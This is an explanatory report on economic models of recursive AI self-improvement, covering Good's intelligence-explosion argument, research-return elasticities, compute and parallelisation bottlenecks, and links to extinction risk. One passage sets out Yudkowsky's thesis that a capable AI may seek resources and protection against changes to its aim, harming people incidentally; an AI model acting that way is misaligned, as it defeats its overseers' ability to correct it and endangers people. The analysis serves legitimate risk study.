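# Economic arguments about recursive self-improvement and AI extinction risk

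## What do economists mean by AI that improves itself, and how did extinction enter the discussion?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next round. AI companies already work partly in this way. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude, the company's AI model, was writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase. People still decided which problems were worth working on.

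Economists have long studied feedback loops of this kind, since research builds on earlier research and the returns from past investment fund new investment. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up without ever more people and machines behind it, and how that would affect the wider economy. Discussions of these questions often include the claim that the process could end in human extinction. Both ideas appear in the work of I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs.

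### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

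If such a machine exists, it can design a better one almost by definition. But Good's intelligence explosion also requires that better designers always make faster progress, which could easily be false. A better designer may face a harder problem, because earlier designers have already made the easy improvements.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) called the crucial assumption behind an intelligence explosion a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the gain after a hundred generations is nearly 14,000-fold. Chalmers also considers how the thesis might fail. If a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the total improvement never exceeds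 about 21 percent. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but there is no intelligence explosion.

Speed is a separate matter. Chalmers repeats a calculation from 1996 by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: if AI designers need two years to double the speed of computers, the same designers on the faster computers need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The arithmetic works only if every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. If each takes twice as much as the one before, the doublings arrive every two years for ever. (Physics would stop the infinite version in any case, as Chalmers notes, though perhaps only far above the human level.)

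### How the argument reached economics

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the missing premise measurable. He asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking power a system gains by using its thinking power on improvement. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, where k was the average number of neutrons that one neutron went on to produce. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. In Chicago in 1942 k reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. For AI he described a "fizzle" with k below one, a "combustion" with k slightly above it, and an "explosion" with k far above it. In a fizzle, for example, 1,000 units of effort might return only their base-ten logarithm, a gain of 3 units, and reinvesting all 1,003 would then return only 3.001. Yudkowsky found evidence pointing both ways.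 A fixed chess program needs exponentially more computing power for each steady gain in playing strength, but human evolution did not need ten times as long for the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as for the step before. Neither case involves a system that redesigns itself, and Yudkowsky presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view to the economist Robin Hanson, while adding that Hanson had not confirmed it. The two had argued since late 2008, mostly about whether one AI project could get far ahead of all the others. They debated first on a blog they shared and then in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to the chronology in Alignment Forum's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff.) Hanson set out his main objection in February 2013, two months before Yudkowsky's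 report, in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Debate, Again*. He wrote that dozens of factors have affected growth over the last few million years, yet the overall rate has jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. He concluded that one more new factor, the ability of an AI to alter its own design, is unlikely to cause another jump. He added that each jump had spread its gains more equally than the last, which counts against a small project taking over the world in a weekend. Three events are little evidence for a forecast, and Hanson called the resulting expectation "useful if weak". He had nonetheless predicted in a 2008 article that machine intelligence would cut the doubling time of the world economy from about 15 years to somewhere between a week and a month, as quoted in a survey of terms by the economist Tom Cunningham (Cunningham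 (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

Growth theorists began studying the loop in 2017, when Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones added it to the standard models of economic growth. In 2026 it entered discussions of politics and the stock market. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later, as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Clark and Favaro published their essay, which Fortune (2026) interpreted as a call for an industry-wide pause. Anthropic also planned to discuss the subject with lawmakers, Axios reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In September several heads of AI companies joined a call to slow down. By November, when Anthropic was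 seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, the critic Eryk Salvaggio was objecting in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the evidence came largely from tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the answer. He argued that progress on such tasks does not necessarily extend to the other abilities that self-improvement requires.

### Which kind of self-improvement?

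Part of the disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) means. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found people using the term for any feedback from AI models to the making of better models, for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and for development that runs without humans. In the loosest sense, RSI is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Favaro and Clark reserve the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote that "We are not there yet". Clark soon afterwards distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI companies. Lermen,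 in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, recalls an older, narrower meaning. In 2008 Yudkowsky had in mind a single AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on, which is quite different from a company full of automated researchers.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists test for *self-sustaining acceleration* rather than use RSI as a technical term. Self-sustaining acceleration means AI progress that keeps getting faster while outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers and the stock of computing power, stay fixed.

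This is a better question than whether AI has replaced the researchers, because AI could do all the research and progress could still slow down as the remaining ideas became harder to find. Progress could also accelerate while people still did some of the research, as long as it did not require a growing number of them. Holding the inputs fixed separates self-improvement from the effect of higher spending, since a company that buys twice as many chips may speed up just because it has more chips. But no AI company holds its inputs fixed, so economists cannot observe the condition directly and have to infer it from elasticities.

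### Elasticities and kinds of growth

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another, with everything else held constant. If 1 percent more researchers make 0.5 percent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5. If the elasticity is the same at every scale, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the number of discoveries, because 4 to the power 0.5 is 2.

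For AI the important elasticity links the *level* of algorithmic efficiency to the *pace* at which it improves. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues give a concrete case: better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model of 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Write A for the level of efficiency and E for the elasticity, counting every route by which a higher A affects further improvement. Suppose that A starts at 1 and at first grows by 10 percent a year, so that

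yearly improvement in A = 0.1 × A^E.

Everything then depends on whether E lies below, at or above one:

| E | Growth rate when A = 1 | When A = 4 | When A = 16 | A after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 4 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 20% | 40% | infinite |

If E is 0.5, efficiency keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. If E is one, efficiency (A) grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If E is above one, each gain raises the growth rate, so the acceleration sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues put E well below one in ordinary industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, which is why steady progress in them has needed more and more research effort. Good's "unquestionably" would therefore be wrong about most technologies, and an explosion would require AI to be a special case.

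The economists' threshold is also stricter than Yudkowsky's reactor analogy suggests. A chain reaction with a constant k of 1.0006, or even 2, grows exponentially, but its growth rate stays constant rather than rising as it does in the table's last row.

The infinity in that row comes from the equation, and no real quantity could reach it. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Aghion, Jones and Jones make a related distinction for the whole economy. In their "Type I" explosion, growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date, whereas in "Type II" output becomes infinite at some date. The equation must fail before that date, so the useful question is how much growth happens before it fails.

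One common reason for failure is that some input runs short. How much a shortage matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimising producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. For example, a laboratory might use 10 units of research labour and 10 units of computing power for experiments to produce 10 results. AI then raises research labour to 1,000 units while computing power stays the same. If the two inputs are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, the elasticity is zero and the laboratory still produces 10 results. Under the standard formula with equal weight on both inputs, it produces just under 20 results if the elasticity is 0.5, 100 if it is one, and 505 if the inputs are perfect substitutes. With an elasticity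 of 0.5, adding more labour could never raise output above 20. A hundredfold increase in AI researchers could therefore raise output a great deal or hardly at all, and a value of E above one today could drop below one once computing power becomes the limit.

### Where extinction comes in

Extinction entered the discussion before the growth equations did. In a 1959 lecture, Good described machines designing better machines and said the result might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem (Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*). His 1965 paper opens instead with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In its best-known sentence, he calls this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".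 Many quotations leave out that condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

The modern term is *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. *P(doom)* informally means a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such an outcome.

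Extinction does not follow from fast progress alone. Yudkowsky's case for extinction risk needs three theses besides the intelligence explosion. The first is that a highly intelligent system can have almost any aim. The second is that human values are too complicated to put into a machine with a simple instruction such as "make people happy". The third is that a capable system, whatever its aim, will tend to seek energy, materials and protection against changes to that aim, so it could harm people without that being its aim. Someone can accept an E of 1.5 and reject any of these theses. Yudkowsky also thought that a sudden takeoff did not have to be bad, but that it makes the outcome depend more heavily on what people do beforehand.

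Acceleration and extinction should be estimated separately because people can reach the same p(doom) from different premises. Someone who gives self-sustaining acceleration a 50 percent chance, and extinction a 10 percent chance if it happens, gets 5 percent by that route. Another person could also get 5 percent while thinking acceleration very unlikely, because dangerous AI might come from ordinary, slower progress. The two would disagree about most economic models of self-improvement. Estimates also differ in what they count as doom and by what date, so it is hard to infer someone's premises from the percentage alone.

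## When does AI that improves AI keep speeding up?

Most economists work out the elasticity E by starting from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how human researchers drive growth. The equation lets them split E into two effects and look for evidence on each in the history of research.

### The idea equation

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. The equation is

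yearly change in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

The constant δ (delta) is the basic productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles yearly progress. Economists usually assume some duplication, and therefore a lower value. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises yearly progress by only 52 percent.

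The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, which is called the "fishing out" effect. If β is zero, a team of constant size improves A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, the same team's yearly percentage improvement falls by about a quarter every time A doubles.

If β is above zero, a constant number of human researchers makes ever smaller percentage gains. Jones explained steady growth by the rising number of researchers. The growth rate of A is δ × L^λ × A^(−β), which stays constant only if the extra researchers exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. This happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as L.

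The ratio λ/β is the *return to research*. If it is 1.5, efficiency doubles one and a half times whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Cunningham and colleagues show that an economist can calculate the ratio from the growth rates of efficiency and research effort, without knowing λ or β separately. This method works only while efficiency grows at a steady rate, so it would fail during an acceleration, when people would most want to know the ratio.

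### AI as the researcher

Recent models of RSI add one step, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already taken in 1985, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of computing power C. If better algorithms halve the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research labour is then L = C × A, and the equation becomes

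yearly change in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, that is, only if the return to research, λ/β, exceeds one. This is the same as the last section's condition that E exceeds one, because E is now 1 + λ − β.

In this model, computing power only multiplies the rate of progress. With λ at 0.6, a company with four times as many chips makes progress 2.3 times as fast, but the extra chips do not affect whether its progress accelerates.

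Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In the table below, the unit of time is the length of the first doubling.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the one before | 0.87 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 5.8 | 10 | 13.9 |
| Time for the next ten | 1.4 | 10 | 27.9 |
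| Time for infinitely many | 7.7 | infinite | infinite |

If the first doubling takes six months and the return is 1.5, efficiency in theory reaches infinity in less than four years. The first ten doublings take almost three years, and the next ten take less than nine months. With a return of 0.8, progress gradually slows, but efficiency still doubles ten times in about seven years, which is a thousandfold gain.

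The return determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. If λ is 1 and β is two-thirds, the return is again 1.5, but each doubling takes only 0.79 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five times the length of the first. Measuring only the return therefore cannot distinguish these cases.

Human population growth was once a loop with a return above one. More people had more ideas about farming, and better farming fed more people. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the doubling times in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). The population took about 140 years to double from 800 million in 1760, then 60 years to double again, then 40. The acceleration ended in the late twentieth century, when families had fewer children even as they became richer. People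 still had new ideas, but higher output no longer led to more people.

The most important link for AI is L = C × A. This is a strong assumption because it means that 1 percent more efficiency always produces 1 percent more research effort. The true figure may be lower if human judgement or experiments limit the work. If it were 0.5 percent, the return to research would have to exceed two, rather than one, for progress to keep speeding up.

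### Estimates for AI software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the most detailed early attempt to estimate the return for AI, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask whether software alone could sustain the loop, where software means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the programs that surround a model. New chips take years of work in factories, so an explosion that did not need them could arrive with much less warning. It would also get around policies that track dangerous AI by counting chips.

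They illustrate the condition with AI researchers who write papers. At first, one AI writes one paper a month, and doubling efficiency takes two papers. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. But if the next two doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

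Eth and Davidson estimate the real return using data from the period when people did the research. Their main source is the research group Epoch AI, which compared efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers. In image recognition, Epoch's central estimate of the return is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Efficiency in that field doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch's central estimates for other software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need to learn, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems.

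Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. The gains from better training algorithms multiply with those from later improvements such as fine-tuning, which might raise the return by up to a factor of two. The efficiency data also largely leave out the new abilities that AI systems gain, and counting these might double the return again. This gives a range of roughly 1 to 4. They cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 because the historical researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, and AI researchers in a software-only loop would not.

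The evidence therefore does not settle which side of the threshold AI software is on. The adjustments are larger than the gap between Epoch's estimate of 1.4 and the threshold, and they rest on judgement rather than measurement. Epoch's image-recognition figure also concerns the computing power needed to *train* a system, whereas the step L = C × A depends on the computing power needed to *run* one. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this, and reply that developers can use more efficient training to build larger and more capable models. For language models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate a return of about one, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

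In its shorter note, Forethought put the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50 percent, if nobody deliberately slowed it. It gave higher chances for two wider loops, about 65 percent for AI that designs better chips and about 80 percent for AI and robots that build more chips. Because the returns of loops that operate together add up, it put the chance that all three combined would accelerate at about 90 percent. Including more of the economy makes acceleration more likely but slower to start, because building factories takes longer than writing software.

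### Why harder ideas do not settle the matter

A common objection is that research in general is becoming less productive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply across the industries, products and firms they studied. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Keeping it going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

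This is strong evidence that β is above zero, but not that the return to research is below one. For chips, the same figures suggest a return above one. Research effort rose eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings. If chip density doubled every two years for about four decades, it doubled roughly twenty times, or about five times for each doubling of research effort. That is a return of about five. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of five to seven from Davidson's earlier work on computing hardware, though they think these may be somewhat too high.

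Progress in chips did not keep speeding up because better chips did not produce more engineers to design the next ones. The number of engineers grew only because companies hired more people, so L did not rise in step with A. A high return produces self-sustaining acceleration only if the technology also does the research that improves it, and AI might be the first technology to do so.

The return to research seems to be lower in the economy as a whole. Research effort has grown faster than income per person for many decades, which suggests a return below one. If AI automated all research and earned this average return, better ideas alone would not make growth accelerate. The case for a software explosion depends on returns to research in AI software being closer to those in chips than to those in the average industry.

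### How fast and how large?

Even a return well above one would eventually have to fall, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. The size of an explosion depends on how far away that limit is, and its speed depends partly on how fast progress already is when people stop taking part in the research.

On the starting speed, Eth and Davidson argue that the chips used to train a leading model could soon run millions of copies of it. They guess that this might cut the doubling time of software from about six months, their estimate for early 2025, to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and the return is 3, the next ones take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If the return is only 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The loop is fizzling, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is perhaps similar to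 the present yearly gain from software, better chips and higher spending put together. (They leave duplicated work out of these examples, so λ is 1.)

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) combined such guesses in a simulation that repeatedly draws the uncertain quantities at random. Their central estimate of the return is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave about a 60 percent chance that full automation would squeeze more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than one year, and only about a 20 percent chance that it would squeeze in more than ten. The first outcome would be a much smaller event than Good's explosion, but it would still leave governments and safety researchers with at most a third of the time they would otherwise have had.

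The weakest part of the estimate is the distance to the limit, which comes from interviews with various people about how much more efficient than the human brain software could become. Reviewers then checked the answers. In the online discussion, a coauthor of the paper agreed that it was "totally fair" to give this number a much wider range, which would put more weight on very dramatic explosions. The 20 percent figure is therefore less certain than the arithmetic behind it might suggest.

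### Ord's objection: the time around the loop

In all the equations so far, every improvement speeds up research immediately. Ord argues that this makes infinite growth look much easier to achieve than it is.

Eth and Davidson use r for the return to research, λ/β, whereas Ord uses r for the exponent on A, 1 + λ − β. Both equal one when λ = β, but they generally differ otherwise. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.5 for Eth and Davidson and 1.2 for Ord.

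Ord first questions the form of the equation. With any exponent on A above one, even 1.001, A becomes infinite at some finite date, which Ord calls *singular* growth. If the yearly change is instead A × log(A), A grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date, as in the "Type I" explosion of Aghion, Jones and Jones. Whether growth is singular depends on the total time that all future gains in A take. For a yearly change of f(A), that time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level of A to infinity, and growth is singular only if it is finite.

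A formula like A × log(A) might describe a population of A researchers who each become a little more productive as the population grows. Ord thinks this would be only a minor point if it were the whole objection, because even slight duplication of work could push growth below this narrow range.

The larger objection concerns what Ord calls the *generation time*, the time it takes to go once around the loop. An AI system has to find an improvement, and the company may have to train a new model before the improvement helps with the next round of research. Suppose A starts at 1 and the yearly change is A². If improvements take effect continuously, A becomes infinite after exactly one year. If they take effect once a year, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42 and 1,806. The growth rate still rises, from 100 percent to 200, 600 and 4,200 percent. But A never becomes infinite, because only finitely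 many rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

Growth can be singular only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If each round takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's example of ever-faster computers, the total time is finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when the total length of all the rounds is finite and A rises without bound. The size of the gain in each round hardly matters. If the rounds shrink fast enough, adding the same amount to A each time is sufficient, and if they do not, no gain per round is large enough.

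Eth and Davidson suggested that the rounds could keep shrinking, even though training takes months, if a company used part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain might make a training run three times shorter and the model ten times larger in computing terms. Training time would then delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Ord replies that every kind of loop probably has a minimum length. Changing the software around a model can take seconds, but this affects only a small part of the process and its benefits soon run out. Better pretraining takes months, and new chip-making machines can take decades.

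Ord seems right that some floor exists, so real growth will not be singular. How much this matters in practice depends on how high the floor is. In the accelerating case from the table, the first doubling takes six months. If each round of the loop yields one doubling and no round can be shorter than three months, the acceleration stops after efficiency has risen 32-fold. If the floor is one month, it has no effect until efficiency has risen about 8,000-fold. Ord therefore recommends that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

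On the path Ord considers most likely, progress starts out exponential, at the speed of human research. Its growth rate rises as AI shortens the rounds, then settles at a much higher constant rate once the rounds can't get any shorter. Finally, A levels off near some limit. Acceleration on this path is self-sustaining, but only for a while. Ord also warns against taking comfort from the lack of a singularity, because a constant tenfold speedup would still deliver a decade of progress every year, with no acceleration after the initial jump.

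Whether AI is "accelerating" can also depend on the scale used to measure it. In chess, the standard Elo rating is a logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so the same progress can be linear in Elo points and exponential in strength. Some measures can even become infinite without the system being infinitely intelligent. For example, if a system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, its average time between failures is infinite. The A in these models also measures efficiency, so if it explodes, the supply of AI labour at a given level of ability explodes. Ord treats this as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

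### A reproduction number for AI research

The mathematician's version of the threshold resembles the reproduction number of an infectious disease, the number of new cases that each case causes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a *recursive reproduction number*

R = χ × a / σ.

Here a is how strongly more capable AI could raise research productivity, σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress becomes harder, and χ (chi) is the share of the potential benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment. The effects of a small improvement grow if R is above one and fade if it is below one, as with k in Yudkowsky's reactor.

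In the Jones equation, measured in logarithms, a is λ and σ is β. If the whole benefit gets through (χ = 1), R equals the return to research. If only half gets through, a return of 1.5 becomes an R of 0.75. So an AI company could have excellent automated researchers and still stay below the threshold because it cannot check and use their results fast enough.

Burtsev's model also includes a delay before improvements lead to better research. The delay does not change the threshold, but it limits the speed above it. However fast the research is, the effect of a small improvement can grow at most R-fold during each delay. With an R of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect takes at least ten months to double. A company could therefore pass the threshold long before anyone noticed, and another company with more chips and staff could make rapid progress while still below it.

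The reproduction number R can also fall again. In Burtsev's simulations, progress becomes harder as AI approaches the limit of current methods, so every acceleration eventually ends. Without feedback, the simulated AI takes 24 years to reach general human-level ability and 96 years to reach superintelligence. With the strongest feedback, it takes 4.5 and 4.95 years. With feedback so weak that R never reaches one, superintelligence arrives after 74 years instead of 96. Nobody has measured a, χ or σ directly, so Burtsev chose these settings to illustrate the mechanism and does not offer the results as forecasts.

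The model also implies that estimates based on a single company's internal data could miss an acceleration in the industry as a whole, because companies learn from each other's papers, products and former employees. Suppose that each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from its rival's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have an R of 1.1.

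## What could hold the loop back?

The models in the last section let the number of AI researchers grow without limit. Real research also needs chips for experiments, time for one result to lead to the next, and data to learn from. If any of these runs short, better algorithms no longer produce proportionately more research, and a loop that starts out accelerating can stall.

### Experiments need chips

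AI researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and data came up in 5. Some participants thought companies could overcome a shortage of computing power by building more, while others saw a physical barrier to explosive growth.

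Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add experiments to the idea equation. They replace research labour L with a combination F(K, L), where K is the computing power available for research:

yearly change in A = δ × F(K, L)^λ × A^(1−β).

When AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, L rises with A but K does not. The condition for lasting acceleration then depends on how easily labour can replace experiments:

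| Elasticity of substitution between labour and compute | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β, as in the last section |
| Exactly 1 | λ × (labour's weight in research) > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so ideas must get easier to find |

If the elasticity is below one, adding researchers raises F only towards a ceiling. Progress could keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier. But then a fixed team of people could set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. So a software explosion looks possible if the elasticity is above one and very unlikely if it is below one.

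They estimated the elasticity from how much companies raised their ratio of chips to staff as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Their data cover only 27 company-years, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and chip prices from cloud rental rates.

Whitfill and Wu first estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 2.58, which implies that one can easily replace the other. They then suppose that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so they measure experiments by dividing research compute by the compute of a full training run. The estimate falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

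Both answers come from the same spending records, which show that companies put a growing share of their research money into compute over the decade. In the first version, compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, so companies were shifting their spending towards the cheaper input, as they would if it could replace staff. The second version looks at the cost of a full-sized experiment, which rose because training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. If the price of compute halves but a full-sized experiment needs ten times as much of it, each experiment costs five times as much. In this version, companies were spending more on an input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

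Neither result is strong enough to settle the question. Taking the size of training runs into account changed the estimate enormously. It should have made no difference if raw compute were the right measure, so this counts against the first version. The second version has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate from Epoch AI, in which experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10 percent. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

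Even the middle case makes an explosion unlikely. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assume an elasticity of exactly one and estimate that compute takes about two-thirds of research spending at OpenAI. That leaves labour a weight of one-third, which cuts the effective return to research to a third of its uncorrected value. Their figures for OpenAI's staff, spending and efficiency gains imply a return of about 0.96 before this correction and 0.32 after it. Their other estimates, based on counts of published papers, start above one but also fall below it after the correction.

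Supporters of the software explosion have two good replies, the first of which is that the ceiling could be high. According to Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, unlimited AI researchers would still speed up software progress about 30-fold if the elasticity were 0.83. (With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, as in the earlier laboratory example, they would only double its pace.) A 30-fold speedup would fit ten years of software progress into four months, though it would not be an explosion if it went no further.

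The other reply is that better algorithms also save compute in experiments. Eth and Davidson point out in Forethought's report that experiments and training runs have become more efficient. If every gain in A reduced the compute needed per experiment in the same proportion, both inputs of F would grow together, and the condition would again be λ > β, whatever the elasticity. This works if researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed ability, which take less compute to train as algorithms improve, but not if useful experiments have to stay close to the frontier. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms improve the experiment and the full training run equally, so the same chips still allow the same number of frontier-sized experiments.

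*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* raises the more general objection that this kind of production function is static. It describes how inputs combine at one moment, whereas an explosion depends on how those inputs change. This is a good reason not to treat an elasticity as a forecast. But Whitfill and Wu put F into an equation for growth, and in that equation an elasticity below one stops the acceleration unless something else, such as experiments that need less compute, offsets it.

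Better historical statistics may not resolve this. Ho and Whitfill point out that counts of a company's staff leave out the academics whose ideas it uses, and that existing data give only an average rate of software progress rather than a year-by-year record. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing the improvements they find. They would also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. But a test at the frontier costs as much as a frontier model, so only a few companies could run it. As a much cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

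### Some steps have to wait for others

If chips were plentiful, the idea equation would still allow some strange results. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so a year of progress takes little more than two hours. The equation accounts for duplicated work, but it doesn't limit how much research can happen at once.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that only so much research effort can be put to use at once (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then build on the results. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at the same time.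 Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's teams of cooperating AI agents as another example. On this view, effective research is the smaller of the available research effort and the amount that current tools can put to use at once.

Computation and coordination both limit how much AI research can be done in parallel. More chips allow more experiments at once, but each training run still consists of steps that depend on earlier steps. A million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid making the same plans, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. They also couldn't try every possible model, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models.

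Whether this prevents an explosion depends on how quickly the limit rises as technology improves. In the last section's accelerating example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the limit makes no lasting difference if it rises at least as fast as A. If it rises more slowly than A but at more than two-thirds of A's rate, efficiency still accelerates, though less sharply. At exactly two-thirds, progress becomes exponential and stops accelerating, and below that it slows down. Trammell's limit is on how much work fits into a round, unlike Ord's related limit, the minimum time around the loop, which restricts how soon one round can follow another.

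Trammell does not claim that this will necessarily delay an explosion. Copies of an AI system start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so replacing human researchers with machines could raise the limit a lot at once. AI researchers could also become more intelligent, not just more numerous, and they presumably won't leave to start a competitor. But copies of one model currently share the same biases, so a large group of them is less useful than its size suggests.

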